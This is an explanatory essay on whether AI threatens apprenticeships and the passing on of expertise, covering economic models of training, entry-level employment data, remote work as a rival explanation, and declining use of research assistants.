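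Some of this work teaches very little. In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, Beane imagines a 12-year-old sculptor's apprentice in ancient Athens who spends his day fetching timber and hauling marble. The economist Luis Rayo told Kellogg Insight that masters deliberately teach slowly, so an apprentice knows little for a long time and has only hard, menial work to offer in return. Routine work can therefore help people become experts even when they learn nothing from it, because masters teach in exchange for it.

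Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, worked out how quickly a profit-maximizing firm would teach a novice who has no money. In their model, the firm first teaches her, for free, just enough to produce about 37% of a fully trained worker's output (1/e, where e ≈ 2.718). She then works in exchange for the rest of her knowledge.

A simplified version shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose that a fully trained worker produces 1 unit a year, that money loses a share *r* of its value for each year people wait for it, and that the firm keeps everything the novice produces until she graduates after *T* years. She can leave at any time, so she stays only if graduating later is worth at least as much to her as leaving now with what she already knows. The most that the firm can have taught her after *t* years is therefore:

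e^(−r(T − t))

The total value of her work to the firm, in today's money, is then T × e^(−rT). This is largest when T is 1/r, which makes her starting output e⁻¹, or 37%. If r is 10%, she trains for ten years. The firm could have taught her everything on the first day, but then she would have had no reason to stay.

### When AI does the routine work

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models apprenticeships when AI can do any work below a certain level of knowledge, so a junior is useful only once she knows more than that. The effect on training depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. As it falls below e, training becomes shorter and the firm has less knowledge to sell, until it may not be worth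 training anyone.

The table extends the simplified version, again with *r* at 10%. A fully trained worker produced 100 before AI.

| Output of a novice who just outperforms AI | Output when fully trained | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 10 years | 100% |
| 50 | 100 | 2 | 6.9 years | 94% |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 49% |
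| 80 | 300 | 3.75 | 10 years | 300% |

In the third row, the firm has to bring the novice up to 80 before she is useful, and can then get work from her only while teaching her the last 20. Shorter training is good for her if she can get it, but the firm also has to pay for recruiting and teaching, so it may not hire her. In the last row, AI also triples what a fully trained person can do, which gives the firm far more to teach her and more reason to hire her.

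The simplified version leaves out the time a firm spends on teaching. Bringing a graduate up to 80 could take a senior lawyer many hours, so firms might stop training juniors long before the value in the last column reached zero. The simplified version also leaves out anything juniors learn from the routine work itself. If they learn a lot from it, the harm is greater than the table shows.

### Learning from a less skilled mentor

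A profession could lose expertise even if every junior still found a job. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) studies tacit knowledge, practical skill that people can't fully write down, such as a banker's sense that something in a financial model is wrong. People learn it by working beside someone who has it.

In Ide's model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Each expert runs one project at a time, made up of routine tasks that novices or machines perform. Novices would like to work for the best experts, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against their future earnings, so the most they can offer is to work for free.

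When machines become able to do more of the tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. Those whom the best experts no longer need go to work for less skilled ones. Output rises at first, because the machines are more productive than novices and more experts can now run projects. But the next generation has learned from worse mentors and will pass on less. In the model, output grows in each period by a factor of:

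(N − I)^θ

*N* is the number of routine tasks in a project, *I* is the number that machines do, and θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. In Ide's illustration, θ is 0.5, machines are twice as productive as novices, and an expert who used to train 1.7 novices now trains 1.2. Growth falls from 30% to 10% a period.

| Periods after the improvement in machines | Output compared with no improvement |
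|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

Judging by Ide's discount rate, a period is about ten years, so society in this example would be better off for roughly 30 years. Ide chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to make a forecast.

The result reverses if AI saves experts enough time. An expert who needs fewer novices for each project but can run twice as many projects may train more people than before. Growth also rises if technology creates new tasks that only people can do. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but says nobody has tracked where the displaced juniors go. There are only anecdotes of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to hire them.

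Research unrelated to AI supports the idea that early colleagues matter. Ide cites a study of a large company that closed its offices and later brought staff back. Young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. In another study, economists who graduated when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions, which had lasting effects on their research. Neither result shows that people simply inherit their mentor's skill, as they do in the model. A talented junior at a mediocre firm can also learn from books, rivals and AI.

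### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

People also learn from strangers. A programmer who solves a difficult problem and posts the answer online helps others who later run into it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model what happens to this shared knowledge when AI gives people good advice about their own situation.

They assume that a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as how soon one will need the money. Each makes the other more valuable. People acquire both through the same effort, and some of the general knowledge becomes available to others. Personal advice from AI gives people less reason to make that effort.

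For example, suppose that working out a problem takes a programmer 5 units of effort, benefits her by 6 units and benefits other people by 20 in total. Without AI, she does it. If AI gives her 5 of her 6 units without any effort, working the problem out herself would add only 1 unit for 5 units of effort, so she stops. She is better off, but other people lose their 20 units of benefit.

In the model, shared knowledge shrinks when people rely on AI's advice and put in less effort, which makes effort less rewarding for the next generation. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, shared knowledge eventually falls to zero, although everyone still gets excellent personal advice. Beyond a certain point, more accurate advice therefore makes people worse off in the long run. Better ways of pooling what people have learned always help in the model.

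According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, the model implies a policy in which governments would ban AI agents until shared knowledge recovered, then permanently cap their accuracy. That would be an extreme step to base on a theory. A cap would also make people's decisions worse immediately to prevent a collapse that may never happen.

The evidence supports only the first part of the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that programmers became less active on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow because they turned to AI, but this doesn't show that programmers as a whole know less. The complete collapse also depends on the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. When they relax that assumption, some knowledge survives, and if AI's discoveries were a perfect substitute for people's, their conclusions would no longer hold.

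In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations never overlap and that the people within each one are identical. Real societies have older people who pass on what they know and people who enjoy learning for its own sake, and both should slow a collapse. Ide's model does have overlapping generations, but knowledge still spreads more slowly in it when juniors lose access to the best experts.

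### What has happened to entry-level jobs

If firms are replacing juniors with AI, employment should fall among young people in the occupations where AI can do most of the work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this decline in records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They reported in November 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed. This figure adjusts for changes that affected everyone at a firm. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable.

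The gap has since widened. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated with data up to June 2026, puts it at 19%, compared with 15% in July 2025. Both figures use a simpler measure than the earlier version did. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of this age group had fallen by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by 10% in the other three. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the first would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 in the second.

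Firms are hiring fewer juniors, not dismissing more of them. The falls in young people's employment are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, with no such pattern where people use it mainly to support their own work. Both findings fit the idea that AI is replacing junior work, as does the lack of any similar gap among experienced workers.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that these facts are descriptive and do not show that AI caused the gap. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms whose records go back to 2018. It shows how much the gap for young workers shrinks after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

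| Adjusted for | Gap for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

The last two estimates are imprecise enough that chance could explain them. Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, but the reason is unclear. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates. Or AI may have reduced it, because students learn much of their degree from textbooks and AI is good at using written knowledge. In that case, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also followed different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

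### Remote work as a rival explanation

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, estimate that working from home explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates. Managers find it harder to train people they rarely see, so they prefer to hire people who need less training.

Their main evidence is when the unemployment gap between younger and older graduates widened. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's blog, the gap widened during the pandemic in jobs that people can do remotely, and stayed wide. In other jobs, it widened in 2020 but soon returned to normal. ChatGPT came out more than two years after the pandemic began, so it cannot have caused the gap to start widening. NPR's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) reports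 that researchers at the London School of Economics reached a similar conclusion from data on new hires in four countries.

Remote work explains much less of the gap in the payroll data, where adjusting for it leaves 15 of the 18 points. But one group of researchers asks why more young graduates are unemployed, while the other asks why fewer young people work in particular occupations. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and becomes a shop manager instead lowers the number of young programmers but doesn't raise unemployment.

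This may also explain why *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no sign of a crisis. Unemployment among recent US graduates in June, July and August 2026, when the new graduates were looking for work, was no higher than usual for the summer. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

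Other studies also conflict. Ide cites one in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to firms that did not, and one from Denmark that found widespread chatbot use but little effect on earnings. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts a study that linked AI exposure to rising employment across whole sectors with one that found less hiring of young people in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release.

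AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap in exposed occupations, but nobody has established how large a part. If AI is the cause, the gap will probably widen as AI improves, whereas firms could narrow a gap caused by remote work by bringing juniors and their managers back to the same office. An 11% fall leaves most of these entry-level jobs in place, so the data do not yet show that a profession has stopped training newcomers.

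### Keeping the job but losing the practice

Employment figures cannot show what work juniors do once they are hired. Beane studied the work trainees did in US teaching hospitals that had begun to use surgical robots. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs help, so a trainee gets to do more and more of each operation. With a robot, the surgeon can do most of the operation alone, and the trainee mainly watches.

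Beane found that only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot, often by practising in ways that hospital rules discouraged. The hospitals had not cut any training posts, so the problem would not have shown up in a count of jobs.

A surgeon controlled every movement of these robots, so they were not AI. The trainees lost practice because the surgeon no longer needed their help. A law partner who can get a draft from AI in a minute may likewise stop asking an associate for one. But the partner can still choose to ask, and a hospital can require surgeons to give trainees the controls for part of each operation.

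### Research assistants and graduate students

Academic research depends on a similar exchange. Research assistants in economics clean data, write code and run the first estimates in return for training, a reference and modest pay. AI can now do much of this work. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) searched the acknowledgements of 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, for signs that economists had stopped using human assistants.

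The share of papers thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% afterwards. That may overstate the change, because 2021 and 2022 were the highest years in the series. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, the fall is 2 to 2.5 percentage points, which is borderline statistically significant. But economists who published in both periods also thanked assistants less often, by 3 to 5 percentage points, so a change in who was writing the papers doesn't fully explain the fall.

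The fall was much larger in a small series of papers on statistical methods. In earlier years, between 29% and 52% of these papers thanked an assistant, but in 2026 only 2 of 28 did. Eight of the 28 disclosed AI use, mostly for drafting and coding. The same economists thanked assistants in 39% of their other papers that year, so they had not stopped employing them. Wallsten noticed this series only after looking at every NBER programme, and a search through many small groups will often turn up an unusual one by chance.

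Elsewhere, the fall was no larger in the fields where more economists said they used AI. Asset pricing had one of the largest falls, 10 points, but none of its 2026 papers mentioned using AI. Economists may use AI without saying so, or something else may have caused the fall. Thanks are an imperfect measure of hiring. Papers also appear long after the work is done, and AI systems that can carry out a whole analysis with little supervision arrived only in 2025, so their effect may not show up for another year or two.

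Wallsten's own study shows how AI may take over work that beginners now do. Claude carried it out under his direction, from collecting the acknowledgments to drafting the text, and ChatGPT ran a separate replication. Reading thousands of acknowledgments and recording what they contain is the kind of job that professors give to assistants. An assistant would have learned little from the repetitive reading, but she might have learned a good deal from helping to decide what counted as thanks and checking whether the results made sense.

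A graduate student faces a harder choice, because her research is also meant to train her. If AI does her analysis, she may finish sooner and have time for a second question, but she may never learn how a careless choice in cleaning the data can create a false result. Wallsten notes that an economist who replaces an assistant with AI has to learn to specify, check and supervise its work. Today's professors can draw on years of doing such analysis themselves.

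The apprenticeship models suggest that a student's supervisor may have different interests from hers. A professor who needs a paper this year benefits if AI does the work, whether the professor or the student delegates it. The student needs skills that will last her whole career, but she may still find it hard to choose the slower way, as in Fudenberg and Levine's model of self-control. Universities are better placed than firms to protect her training, because they exist partly to provide it and often pay for it with fees and grants. They could require a student to do one complete analysis herself before she delegates any to AI, much as medical educators want trainees to show that they can reason without AI before they use it.

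### Starting on harder problems

Optimists expect juniors to skip the drudgery and reach interesting work sooner. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo says AI raises both the floor, the least a junior must know to be useful, and the ceiling, what she can do when fully trained. If the ceiling rises faster, juniors start on more advanced work, have more to learn and are worth more to the firms that train them. This case is the last row of the earlier table.

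Research on practice gives this view some support. A junior lawyer reviewing her five-hundredth standard contract is probably learning very little. If she spent that time on a difficult negotiation, and a senior colleague explained what she missed, she could become an expert faster than her predecessors did.

The juniors in the patent-lawyer trial wrote better drafts with AI but showed no improvement in judging drafts without it. Garicano calls the skill level people need to supervise AI the "supervision threshold". A junior below it competes with AI, while one above it can use AI to do far more. He warns that the threshold will keep rising as AI improves, so juniors will need more skill before anyone has a reason to employ them.

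Someone has to pay for training beginners until they reach the threshold. Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for some years after they qualify, instead of paying for their training with routine work. This would be hard to enforce if they could leave for a rival. Garicano points to Singapore, where the government refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, and suggests that competing firms could share the cost of training people whom any of them might later hire. Both economists also want universities to bring students closer to the threshold before they start work. That would move the cost from employers to students and taxpayers, and universities would have to teach judgment that juniors have until now mostly learned on the job.
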